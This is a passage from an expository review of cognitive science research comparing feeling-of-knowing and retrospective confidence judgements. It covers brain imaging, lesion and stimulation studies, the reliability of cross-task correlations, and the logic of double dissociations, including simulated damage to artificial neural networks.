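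Brain stimulation studies give another reason to distinguish the level of confidence from its accuracy. In the orbitofrontal experiment described earlier, stimulation raised people's confidence and made it less accurate. *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* reports that medial stimulation affected people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The researchers had made no prediction about monitoring accuracy because earlier studies had not conclusively linked the area to it.

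To find the basis of monitoring ability, researchers need brain measures that predict monitoring accuracy, which are harder to obtain than measures of confidence level. Confidence varies from trial to trial, so researchers can compare high and low confidence within each participant. Monitoring accuracy is calculated over many trials, so a participant usually provides only one score, and researchers have to relate differences between people's scores to differences between their brains. Vaccaro and Fleming found 36 studies of confidence level, which gave nine clusters in regions including medial and lateral prefrontal cortex. They found only 11 studies of monitoring accuracy, which gave no cluster that survived statistical correction. With a looser threshold, a region at the front of the right prefrontal cortex was associated with monitoring accuracy but not with confidence level. This result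 is only a lead for further research.

The individual studies of accuracy that Fleming and Dolan describe are the best imaging evidence for their proposal:

- For FOK, ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when the judgements were accurate.
- For JOLs, people who predicted their memory better had more ventromedial activity on the trials they predicted correctly.
- For retrospective confidence, people with more accurate ratings had more grey matter in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front and side of the brain. This was the perceptual experiment that held task performance constant, so differences in performance can't explain the result.
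- In another study of retrospective confidence, people with more accurate ratings had more activity in a nearby region during a test of visual working memory, which is memory for what one has just seen.

Prospective judgements were linked to medial regions and retrospective ones to lateral regions, as the proposal predicts. But these studies have the same weakness as the lesion studies, because the two kinds of judgement were about different material. The prospective judgements were about remembering learned material, while the retrospective ones were about perception or very recent memory.

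Larger studies don't necessarily include both judgements. *Neural correlates of metacognition in education* (Fleur, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) analysed brain structure and confidence accuracy in 160 students, using one task with words and one with dots. The students rated their confidence only after answering, so the study can't show whether the same anatomy would predict FOK accuracy.

Accuracy may also depend on how brain regions communicate, which a map of activity could miss. Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) combined brain stimulation with imaging to examine this idea in *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*. In the kind of model they tested, some regions represent how difficult a decision is, and the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, uses that information to judge performance. If so, two judgements could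 use mostly the same regions and still differ in accuracy because one connection works better than another.

### Direct comparisons since 2018

In *Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments*, Irak, Soylu and Yavuz (2023) compared the judgements in 82 people, a much larger group than Chua's. They used scalp electrodes, which record the timing of brain activity precisely but are poor at locating its source. Participants judged their memory for general knowledge and for newly learned word pairs.

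FOK and retrospective confidence produced similar waveforms, but for general knowledge the response was larger for FOK about 280 to 450 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and for word pairs it was larger for confidence at about 183 to 294 milliseconds. Irak and colleagues conclude that the judgements are distinct processes that rely on widely distributed brain areas, not only the frontal lobes.

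The evidence that the two judgements have a distributed basis is more convincing than the evidence that they rely on distinct processes. If each judgement had its own mechanism, we might expect the difference between them to look similar for both kinds of memory, but its direction reversed. Participants also judged their FOK straight after rating their confidence, so the order could have contributed to the differences.

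Stimulation studies also favour a shared system. In *Neural correlates of metacognition*, Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 of these studies, comprising 52 experiments, to test whether prospective and retrospective judgements rely on separate circuits. They concluded that both depend on the anterior and lateral prefrontal cortex, the premotor cortex and the precuneus. This is evidence against the idea that lateral cortex contributes only to retrospective judgements. It is less informative about the proposed role of medial cortex, since Saccenti and colleagues recommend the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a target for future experiments.

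The stimulation results are also inconsistent. Chua and Ahmed improved FOK accuracy by stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but *Lack of effects of online HD-tDCS over the left or right DLPFC* reports no effect of stimulating the same area on either side during a task with FOK ratings.

A behavioural study shows why the two judgements might differ in the brain even if people monitor both in the same way. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) asked 26 people to detect a faint target in a brief display and to rate their confidence either before or after. Ratings made afterwards were higher when the person had answered correctly. Ratings made beforehand had no significant relation to success, and the difference between these two relationships was itself significant. As in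 Yoshida and colleagues' dot task, people made their predictions before seeing the display, and here they had no clue to how hard it would be. For that reason alone, a brain scan during this task would probably show differences between the judgements.

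## Does accuracy in either judgement carry over from one kind of task to another?

Accuracy in retrospective confidence partly carries over. People who are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in one task tend to be somewhat better at it in others. However, it seems that damage to the front of the brain can impair this ability in perception tasks without impairing it in memory tasks. Researchers know much less about FOK. One study that measured both judgements in the same people found that FOK accuracy was more task-specific, but most of the evidence comes from separate studies with different tasks and measures.

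### Confidence about dots and confidence about words

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, compared confidence in perception and memory in the same patients. Seven had damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, and 11 had damage to the temporal lobes. At least six months earlier, surgeons had removed tissue from both groups to treat tumours or epilepsy. Nineteen healthy people served as controls.

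Participants completed 200 trials of each task. In the perception task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and participants chose the circle with more dots. The difference shrank by one dot after two right answers in a row and grew by one after a wrong answer, which kept everyone's performance at a similar level. In the memory task, participants studied a list of 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and chose the word from each pair that had been on the list. After each choice in either task, they rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6.

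The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose correctly, which was about 65% of the time for dots and 70% to 74% for words. Their average confidence was also similar. The differences appeared in the meta-d′ ratio, which compares monitoring accuracy with what task performance would predict:

| Group | Average ratio for perception | Average ratio for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage (7) | 0.46 | 1.04 |
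| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy controls (19) | 0.88 | 1.09 |

For the patients with anterior prefrontal damage, the 95% interval was 0.28 to 0.64 for perception and 0.78 to 1.29 for memory. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether their answers about dots were correct, but a normal guide for their answers about words. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues found a significant interaction (p = 0.010), which Yoshida and colleagues did not, so the gap between these patients and the controls was larger for perception than for memory. This difference remained after they adjusted for IQ, gender and lesion size.

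The result is still a single dissociation, so perception may just be harder to monitor. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues think this unlikely, because both tasks required a choice between two options followed by the same kind of rating. But the controls also had a lower ratio for dots than for words, and other studies of healthy people have found the same difference. Ruling out a difference in difficulty would require patients with the opposite pattern, but the temporal lobe group's confidence was normal in both tasks.

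This study also complicates the anatomical claim. Both of its judgements were retrospective, so if the anterior prefrontal cortex supported retrospective confidence in general, the patients' confidence about words should have been impaired too. Perhaps the important difference is between perception and memory rather than between judgements made before and after an answer. The imaging studies that best support the medial-lateral proposal used different material for the two judgements, so a difference in subject matter could also explain their results.

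Fleming, Ryu and colleagues mention a version of this idea in which lateral areas monitor information from the outside world and medial areas monitor information from memory. They could not test it because their patients' lesions varied too much in location. A later study, *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, found evidence against dividing metacognition this way. Frontal damage can also make confidence about memory inaccurate, as it did for famous faces in Pannu and colleagues' patients, so the normal result for word lists may not extend to other material.

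### General and task-specific confidence signals

A perception task with dots and a memory task with words differ in their stimuli as well as in the ability they test. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Morales, Lau and Fleming, 2018) used words and abstract shapes in both tasks to reduce this problem. In a brain scanner, participants chose either the brighter of two items or the one they had just studied. The 24 people in the final analysis were right 77% of the time in the perception task and 78% in the memory task.

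The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones by brain activity in one task, then tested it on the other task. It did better than chance in two regions near the brain's midline: an area around the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, and the precuneus, in the medial parietal lobe. These regions therefore seem to carry a general confidence signal.

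In the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, by contrast, the classifier worked only when the training and test trials came from the same task. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A general signal and a task-specific one can therefore exist in the same brain, so metacognition may be both domain-general and domain-specific.

These patterns reflect the level of people's confidence, not its accuracy. Morales and colleagues also looked for brain regions where the classifier worked better in people with more accurate confidence, but none passed the statistical correction for testing the whole brain.

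Their behavioural data showed no carry-over either. Across the 24 people, the correlation between monitoring accuracy in the two tasks was −0.08. A second analysis, which allowed for the uncertainty in each person's score, gave 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.83. That interval includes both zero and a very strong correlation, so 24 people were far too few to settle the question.

### Why correlations between tasks are hard to measure

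Monitoring accuracy seems to carry over best between similar tasks. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people's monitoring accuracy was strongly correlated between two visual tasks, although their performance on the tasks was not. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, pooled earlier studies and found an overall correlation in monitoring accuracy between perceptual tasks, but inconclusive evidence of a correlation between perception and memory.

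Differences in format may explain some of the conflicting results. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018) compared two earlier studies. The study that found a correlation between vision and memory had asked people to choose between two options in both tasks, while the study that found none had used this format for one task and yes/no questions for the other. When Lee and colleagues gave 100 people a choice between two options in both tasks, they found a correlation of 0.31.

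Unreliable scores are a more general problem. Reliability is the correlation between the scores that people would get on two equivalent versions of the same test. If each person's score contains a lot of chance variation, the scores from two tasks will correlate weakly even when the underlying abilities are closely related. The standard formula is:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

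If the true correlation between two abilities is 0.6 but each score has a reliability of 0.3, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.18, which a study of a few dozen people would usually miss. Monitoring scores are especially prone to low reliability because they compare a person's right answers with their wrong ones, and someone who does well gives few wrong answers.

*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, by Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), tested 181 students on four tasks of 40 trials each. The students chose which word had appeared with another in a list of pairs, answered general-knowledge questions and compared circles of dots. In the fourth task, called "executive", they briefly saw a string such as 7A5N2, then chose the sum of its numbers followed by its letters (here, 14AN). Every question had two options, and the students rated their confidence after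 each answer.

The researchers calculated the correlations in two ways. The simple method estimates a meta-d′ ratio for each person in each task and correlates the estimates. The hierarchical method fits one statistical model to everyone's data and allows for the uncertainty in each person's score:

| Pair of tasks | Simple correlation | Hierarchical correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.10 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) |
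| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) |
| Word pairs and executive | 0.18 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.21 | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) |
| Dots and executive | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) |
| General knowledge and executive | 0.12 | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) |

The simple correlations average 0.15 and the hierarchical ones 0.48. By the formula above, reliabilities of about 0.3 would be enough to produce that gap. Many earlier reports that metacognition is domain-specific were based on non-significant simple correlations in samples of 23 to 52 people, so they are weak evidence that no relation exists.

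The larger correlations also need some caution because they depend on the model's assumptions. Mazancieux and colleagues had publicly committed to a different analysis, using AUROC, and adopted the hierarchical model after collecting the data, with good reason, since AUROC depends on task performance. In simulations with 40 trials per task, the hierarchical method also came closer to the true correlations, though its advantage disappeared with 400 trials. However, they generated the simulated data using estimates from their own model, so the simulations show only that the method works if the model is right.

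Surprisingly, monitoring accuracy for general knowledge correlated more strongly with accuracy for dots (0.69) than with accuracy for word pairs (0.41), even though general knowledge and word pairs both test memory. The intervals for the two correlations overlap, however. The researchers suggest that difficulty explains the link. People can see when two circles contain similar numbers of dots, and they share a sense of which facts are obscure, but they have fewer clues to whether they will remember a particular word pair. If this is correct, some of the apparent generality comes from skill at judging how hard questions are, which people could have even with little insight into their own answers.

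Researchers still summarise this literature in opposite ways. *Intention offloading* found that monitoring accuracy correlated between two perceptual tasks but not between those tasks and a memory task, and it describes most previous results as domain-specific. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* describes self-monitoring as largely domain-general. The reliability problem favours the second description, at least for tasks with the same format. But even if the hierarchical estimates are accurate, accuracy in one task accounts for about 8% to 48% of the variation in accuracy in another, so abilities specific to each task could still explain much of the variation.

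### Feeling of knowing for new and old knowledge

Research on FOK has mostly compared episodic memory, which covers particular experiences such as having seen a word on a list a few minutes ago, with semantic memory, which covers general knowledge such as what an electron is. Earlier studies suggested that people with Alzheimer's disease have inaccurate FOK for newly learned material and normal FOK for general knowledge, but those studies tested the two in different patients.

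Meunier-Duperray, Souchay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the domain specificity and the neural correlates of memory unawareness*, tested feeling of knowing in episodic and semantic tasks among 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy older adults. In the episodic task, participants studied 20 word pairs, such as "nuclear–electron", and then tried to recall the second word from the first. In the semantic task, they tried to produce words from 20 definitions. For each item, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, then tried to pick it from five related words. The words used in one task for some participants were used in the other task for others, so word difficulty can't explain a difference between tasks.

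The results depended on the measure:

| Measure | Task | Alzheimer's patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" predictions that proved right | Episodic | 35% | 67% |
| "Yes" predictions that proved right | Semantic | 46% | 65% |
| AUROC | Episodic | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| AUROC | Semantic | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The patients' "yes" predictions proved right less often for newly learned words than for general knowledge, and the difference between tasks was larger for them than for the controls. This apparent dissociation was expected, but it could reflect poorer memory rather than poorer monitoring, because the measure depends on both. Someone who answers "yes" to every question will score exactly their recognition rate without monitoring anything. The patients recognised fewer words than the controls, and some of them gave the same prediction every time.

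AUROC corrects for a person's tendency to say "yes" or "no", and it showed no significant difference between groups or tasks and no interaction. However, this is poor evidence that the patients' FOK was intact, because the healthy controls scored barely above chance and so had almost no accuracy for the disease to reduce. Meunier-Duperray and colleagues calculated AUROC only from unrecalled words. A typical control had about 13 of these in the episodic task, each with only a yes or no prediction. The researchers decided against the meta-d′ ratio because it would have needed more trials than the patients could manage.

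An earlier study, *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2021), has the same weakness. It used similar tasks with 44 people who had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory that does not amount to dementia. Each person's score was the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so 0 means chance. The 23 people who developed Alzheimer's disease within four years had scored 0.03 for newly learned words, compared with 0.29 for healthy controls. For general knowledge they had scored 0.15, slightly higher than the controls' 0.11.

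These results are weak evidence for a selective loss of episodic FOK in the earliest stage of the disease. The difference between the groups in episodic FOK was not significant (p = 0.11). The controls' accuracy for general knowledge was not reliably better than chance, so an impairment in the patients would have been hard to detect on that task.

If episodic FOK suffers more in Alzheimer's disease, patients may be losing the information they base the judgement on while keeping the ability to judge. People may base FOK for recent material partly on fragments they recall, such as what they were thinking when they studied a word. Controls said they remembered details of studying 47% of the words they recognised, compared with 6% for patients. People who reported more of these memories made more correct "yes" predictions, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation with AUROC was only 0.21 and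 was not significant, so the fragments may have helped people recognise words more than they helped them judge which words they would recognise.

Meunier-Duperray and colleagues mention that patients' scores on the episodic and semantic tasks were correlated, which hints that FOK accuracy does carry over. They give no figure, and if the correlation involved the share of correct "yes" predictions, it may only mean that patients with better memories did better on both tasks.

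### Both judgements in the same people

Comparing a correlation for confidence from one study with a correlation for FOK from another can't establish that the judgements differ in domain generality, because the studies differ in participants and tasks, and often in how they score accuracy. A direct test would measure both judgements in the same people, for at least two kinds of material.

*Metacognitive domain specificity in feeling-of-knowing but not retrospective confidence* (Mazancieux, Dinze and colleagues, 2020) compared the two judgements across episodic and semantic memory. Accuracy carried over between the two kinds of memory for confidence but not for feeling of knowing (FOK). This is the most direct support for the claim that the judgements differ. It would be stronger if FOK scores were shown to be as reliable as confidence scores. FOK scores are usually based on fewer questions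 because they exclude recalled answers, which could make them less reliable. Less reliable scores would correlate more weakly between tasks even if both judgements were equally general.

Feeling of knowing (FOK) and confidence are hard to compare outside memory. People can rate their confidence in almost any kind of answer, including a choice between circles of dots, but they can only have an FOK about something they might remember. Most of the evidence that confidence accuracy carries over between tasks has no FOK equivalent, because it comes from comparing memory with perception and reasoning. The fairest comparison for FOK is therefore the correlation between confidence accuracy for word pairs and for general knowledge, which was 0.41 by the hierarchical method and 0.05 by the simple one.

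Comparisons between different kinds of judgement face the same problem of reliability. Leonesio and Nelson (1990) found that people's different prospective judgements of the same items were weakly correlated, but this doesn't show whether people who are accurate in one judgement are also accurate in another. Kelemen, Frost and Weaver (2000) measured accuracy directly on four tasks, including FOK and judgements of learning, and repeated them a week later. Individual differences in memory and average confidence were stable across tasks and sessions, but differences in monitoring accuracy were not.

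If people's feeling-of-knowing accuracy one week barely predicts their feeling-of-knowing accuracy the next, it could hardly predict their accuracy in a different judgement. Kelemen and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against a general metacognitive ability, though it is often cited as evidence against one. Before testing whether accuracy carries over between tasks, researchers need to ask each person enough questions for accuracy on half of them to predict accuracy on the other half.

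## Do separate impairments prove separate mechanisms?

Separate impairments make separate mechanisms more likely but do not prove them. People might instead have a single monitoring process that uses different information before and after an answer. Damage to that process, or to one of its sources of information, could then make only one judgement look impaired. How plausible this is depends on what people base each judgement on.

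### What a feeling of knowing is based on

Hart proposed that people have direct access to an answer they can't recall. They check whether memory holds it and can sense that it is there. Fleming and Dolan point out that this view predicts a close match between what people feel they know and what they do know, because the judgement and the later test draw on the same information. FOK is only modestly accurate, which is easier to explain if people infer from clues whether they are likely to know the answer.

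FOK depends partly on how familiar the question seems. Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer to an arithmetic problem or calculate it. People who had often seen the numbers in a problem tended to choose retrieval, even when the problem combined those numbers in a new way and they could not have known the answer. Similarly, Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) found that FOK for the second word of a pair was higher when people had seen the first word more often, although this did not help them remember the second.

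People also base their FOK on how much comes to mind during the search. Koriat (1993) asked people to memorise short strings of letters and later recall as many letters as they could. Their FOK for a string rose with the number of letters they produced, whether or not the letters were right. It still predicted recognition, because most of the letters that came to mind were right. On this account, FOK can be accurate without direct access to the answer.

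*Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* (Schwartz and Cleary, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the tip-of-the-tongue state, the feeling that a word is about to come. A person may fail to recall the word because they can't reach its sound, while the feeling comes from a familiar question or from related facts they have retrieved. In that case, different processes produce the memory failure and the feeling about it. Brain damage could therefore make FOK less accurate by removing useful clues, even if the person's ability to judge from clues is intact.

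### What confidence can add

People rating their confidence in an answer can use many of the same clues, but they can also consider how easily the answer came to mind and how quickly they gave it. Fleming and Dolan report experiments in which people performed equally well in two conditions but were not equally confident. If confidence reflected only the evidence behind the choice, as the simplest theory holds, it should have been the same in both conditions.

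Confidence may also draw on evidence that arrives after the decision. Fleming and Dolan describe a model by Pleskac and Busemeyer in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to choose, then keeps accumulating it until they rate their confidence. The choice and the rating use the same running total at different times. This is consistent with how people in fast tasks sometimes notice a mistake while making it and change their response, although they have seen nothing new.

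Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, tested whether giving an answer makes confidence more accurate. Participants had 20 seconds to work on each of 30 anagrams. A word then appeared for about a third of a second, and they decided whether it was the solution. Half the words were solutions, and the others differed from the solution by one or two letters, as "senator" differs from "toaster". One group rated their confidence after deciding, another after seeing the word but before giving their decision, and a third before seeing the word.

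The researchers analysed 86 people, who answered about 71% to 74% of the questions correctly. For each group, they estimated how much the odds of being right rose with each step up the four-point confidence scale:

| When people rated their confidence | Slope | Odds of being right multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| After seeing the word, before giving a decision | 0.40 | 1.5 |
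| Before seeing the word | 0.29 | 1.3 |

Confidence was most informative after the decision. The difference from the group who had not seen the word is fairly clear (p = 0.003) but unsurprising, since those people had less information. The comparison with the group who had seen the word is more interesting, because both groups had the same information from the task. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.09, which is not significant.

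If the difference is real, making the response may provide information. People who saw the word before rating their confidence could already have decided silently, so they mainly lacked the response. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* draws a similar conclusion from several comparisons, in which confidence was more closely related to performance only after people had made the movement. Siedlecka and colleagues also mention an experiment in which magnetic stimulation made people less confident when it targeted the brain area that prepares the response they had not chosen.

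*Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compared the two kinds of judgement within the same people. The 39 people in the analysis completed 200 trials, choosing which of two circles contained more dots. They rated their confidence after every choice and, before every fifth trial, predicted their chance of getting it right. Their pay depended partly on how accurate these probabilities were.

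Confidence separated right choices from wrong ones better than predictions did. The AUROC for predictions was indistinguishable from chance. Across people, accuracy in one judgement did not significantly correlate with accuracy in the other (−0.25, p = 0.13).

These results are weak evidence for two separate abilities, because the design gave people almost nothing on which to base their predictions. The difference in the number of dots was the same on every trial, and people made each prediction before the dots appeared. Someone with perfect knowledge of their own ability would have given the same prediction every time and scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The weak correlation is also uninformative, because scores that mostly reflect chance can't correlate reliably with anything.

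People were more confident when they had just chosen correctly or quickly. Their predictions depended on their previous prediction and on their confidence over the past four trials. A model in which people updated their predictions from their recent confidence fitted the data better than one in which they used their actual successes and failures. In this task, then, confidence after one choice influenced predictions about later ones, so impaired confidence judgements could also impair predictions.

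People who were overconfident in their predictions also tended to be overconfident after answering (a correlation of 0.43). In Otomo and Kawachi's experiment, people were underconfident on average both before and after the task. One explanation for these findings is that people turn evidence into a rating in much the same way for both judgements.

### One monitor with different inputs

Instead of two monitors, people could have one that usually receives weaker information before an answer than after it. A simple model shows how damage to this monitor could look like damage to only one judgement.

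Suppose, as in the theory behind d′, that the monitor's evidence for right items and for wrong items forms two bell curves of equal width. Let *d* be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The difference in evidence between a random right item and a random wrong one then has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so:

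AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose that *d* is 0.5 for FOK and 1.2 for confidence in a healthy person. The table shows two ways in which damage might weaken the evidence for both judgements:

| Condition | *d* for FOK | AUROC for FOK | *d* for confidence | AUROC for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
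| Healthy | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Damage halves both *d* values | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Damage subtracts 0.5 from both | 0 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

When damage halves both values, the conclusion depends on whether researchers test each judgement against chance or compare how far each one fell. With 40 right and 40 wrong items for each judgement, chance alone gives AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.065. The patient's confidence, at 0.66, is clearly above chance, but their FOK, at 0.57, is not, so a researcher testing against chance would naturally report that the patient has lost FOK and kept accurate confidence. But AUROC fell by 0.14 for confidence and only 0.07 for FOK, so a researcher comparing the drops would conclude that confidence had suffered more.

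If damage instead subtracts the same amount from both values, the comparison reverses, and AUROC falls more for FOK (0.14) than for confidence (0.11). Even a significant interaction between patient group and type of judgement may therefore reflect how a shared loss appears on the AUROC scale, rather than damage to a separate mechanism. The interaction is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms if it remains when researchers use *d* instead of AUROC and compare both proportional and absolute losses.

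The one-monitor account also calls for caution, because it can fit almost any single result if researchers choose the strength of each input after seeing the result. To test it, they need to measure the inputs separately or predict the pattern in advance.

### How the tests can create a difference

Because FOK tests leave out the answers a person recalled, they remove many of the items that the person knows best.

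Suppose a person is asked 100 questions and has a strong memory of the answers to 30, a partial memory of 30 others and no memory of the remaining 40. On a recognition test, they get 95% of the strong items right, 60% of the partial ones and 25% of the unknown ones. If they judged all 100 by memory strength, their AUROC would be 0.82. But if they recall all the strong items, the FOK test contains only the other 70, and the AUROC falls to 0.68 even though their ability to judge their memory hasn't changed.

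Brain damage can distort this score in either direction. If damage prevents the person from recalling half of the strong items but leaves the memories intact, those 15 items enter the FOK test and the AUROC rises to 0.78, so the patient would appear to have better FOK than a healthy person. If damage destroys partial memories instead, the AUROC falls. Matching patients and controls on recognition helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the items left in the FOK test are comparable.

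The selection also makes the difference in timing less clear. FOK judgements predict performance on a later test, but as Siedlecka and colleagues note, people give them after trying and failing to recall the answer. The judgements may therefore be partly about that failed attempt. People may use what happened during it, just as people rating their confidence may use how quickly an answer came.

Differences in reliability can also make a shared impairment look selective. Random variation widens the spread of people's scores, so a difference between groups looks smaller relative to that spread. Suppose that an injury reduces true accuracy in both judgements by one standard deviation. The observed difference will be about 0.89 standard deviations on a score with a reliability of 0.8, but about 0.55 on a score with a reliability of 0.3. A small study might detect the first difference and miss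 the second, although the injury affected both judgements equally.

### What a double dissociation rules out

A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run, even though both use the same knee. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 partly to deal with this problem.

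However, a poorly defined double dissociation may still reflect how demanding the tasks are. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains an argument by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice about two tasks that depend on the same system. Performance on one task may hold up under mild damage and collapse under severe damage, while performance on the other declines steadily. These invented scores apply his argument to FOK and confidence, with accuracy as a percentage of normal:

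| Patient | FOK | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 70 | 95 |
| B, severe damage | 40 | 20 |

Two patients can appear to have opposite impairments even if one has more damage to the same system. Patient A does better on confidence than on FOK and patient B does the reverse, but A does better than B on both judgements. To rule out a difference in the amount of damage, A must do better than B on one judgement and worse on the other, because more damage to a shared system could not improve either score.

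Even this crossover doesn't exclude every account based on one process. The explanation assumes that having more of some resource never makes performance worse, which isn't always true. Suppose that healthy people have a moderate level of some property, and that too much of it impairs FOK while too little impairs confidence. One patient could then lose only FOK because the property increased, and another only confidence because it decreased. Davies describes simulations in which Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation in a network by varying a single setting, which controlled how strongly some of its units responded to their input.

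Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued for this reason that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which is a relation between two tasks that changes direction. Performance on the tasks rises or falls together across some conditions and moves in opposite directions across others. Testing for this requires at least three conditions or groups, as in these invented AUROC scores:

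| Group | FOK | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Patient group A | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Patient group B | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Both scores are lower in group A than in healthy people, but group B has lower FOK and higher confidence than group A. If a single property steadily raised or lowered each score, the two scores would either always move together or always move in opposite directions. Neither pattern fits all three rows, so at least two properties must differ between the groups.

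A single monitor could have both of those properties. Group B might have weaker memory traces, which would reduce the information available for FOK, while group A might be less able to notice how quickly an answer came, which would reduce the information available for confidence. One process could still use both to make judgements. A reversed association would therefore rule out a single source of impairment, but not a single monitor. Small samples can also produce a reversed association by chance, so the differences in both directions have to be statistically reliable.

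### Double dissociations in artificial networks

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to test directly whether a double dissociation requires a separate component for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a network that had learned to convert the spelling of words into their meanings. The network had no separate components for concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract words, such as "loss", because both kinds used all of its connections.

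The network's forward connections from spelling gave a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of feedback connections gradually corrected it. When Plaut removed 20% of the forward connections, the network became much worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections in the feedback loop, it became worse at concrete words than at abstract ones. A psychologist who saw only these results might conclude that the network had one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

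The explanation was that the two kinds of word relied on each stage to different degrees. Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning, and these features tended to occur together, so the network learned to correct errors in concrete words better. It could therefore still read concrete words after a poor first approximation, but it had more trouble with them when the correction stage failed.

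Double dissociations can still be informative, despite Plaut's result. His network had two pathways with different functions, and damaging one typically had different effects from damaging the other. One could correctly infer from the dissociation that the network had more than one functional part, but not that each pathway served one kind of word. Similarly, FOK and confidence could rely to different degrees on two stages of one process, such as an initial impression of familiarity and a later check of whatever comes to mind.

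Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only two sets of connections, one from spelling to meaning and one among the units for meaning. They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each, which gave them 100 simulated patients. They then removed a random 10% to 80% of the connections in one set at a time. After damage to the connections from spelling, most simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage in the same place could therefore produce opposite impairments. Damage to the other set almost always affected concrete words more, so even this simple network had developed some specialisation.

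These opposite impairments were partly a matter of chance, because each simulated patient had lost different connections. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations may be just the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers examine enough patients and report the most unusual, they will find some with opposite patterns. This objection is strongest against studies of single patients. It applies less to average results from patient groups, such as those with inaccurate FOK, but matters again when researchers pick out a group's most impaired members and look for shared damage.

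Recovery can also enlarge a small difference. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that had learned to read single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, it read some kinds of word only slightly better than others, but retraining turned this into a strong dissociation. Many patients take part in studies months or years after their injury, so their impairments may partly reflect how the brain adapted rather than how it worked before.

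### Evidence rather than proof

Defenders of the method reply that it was never meant to provide logical proof. Davies argues that psychologists use double dissociations as other scientists use evidence, by asking which theory explains them best. The evidence can still have value when rival theories are possible, because the rivals also have to be plausible and fit the other findings. Teuber did write that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but by 1968 the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty.

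Comparing patients with separate impairments has changed theories of memory. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory, since he could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, a patient who could hardly repeat two digits but learned new material normally. When Warrington first suggested that such a patient existed, Shallice told her that it was theoretically impossible. KF's results led psychologists to favour theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

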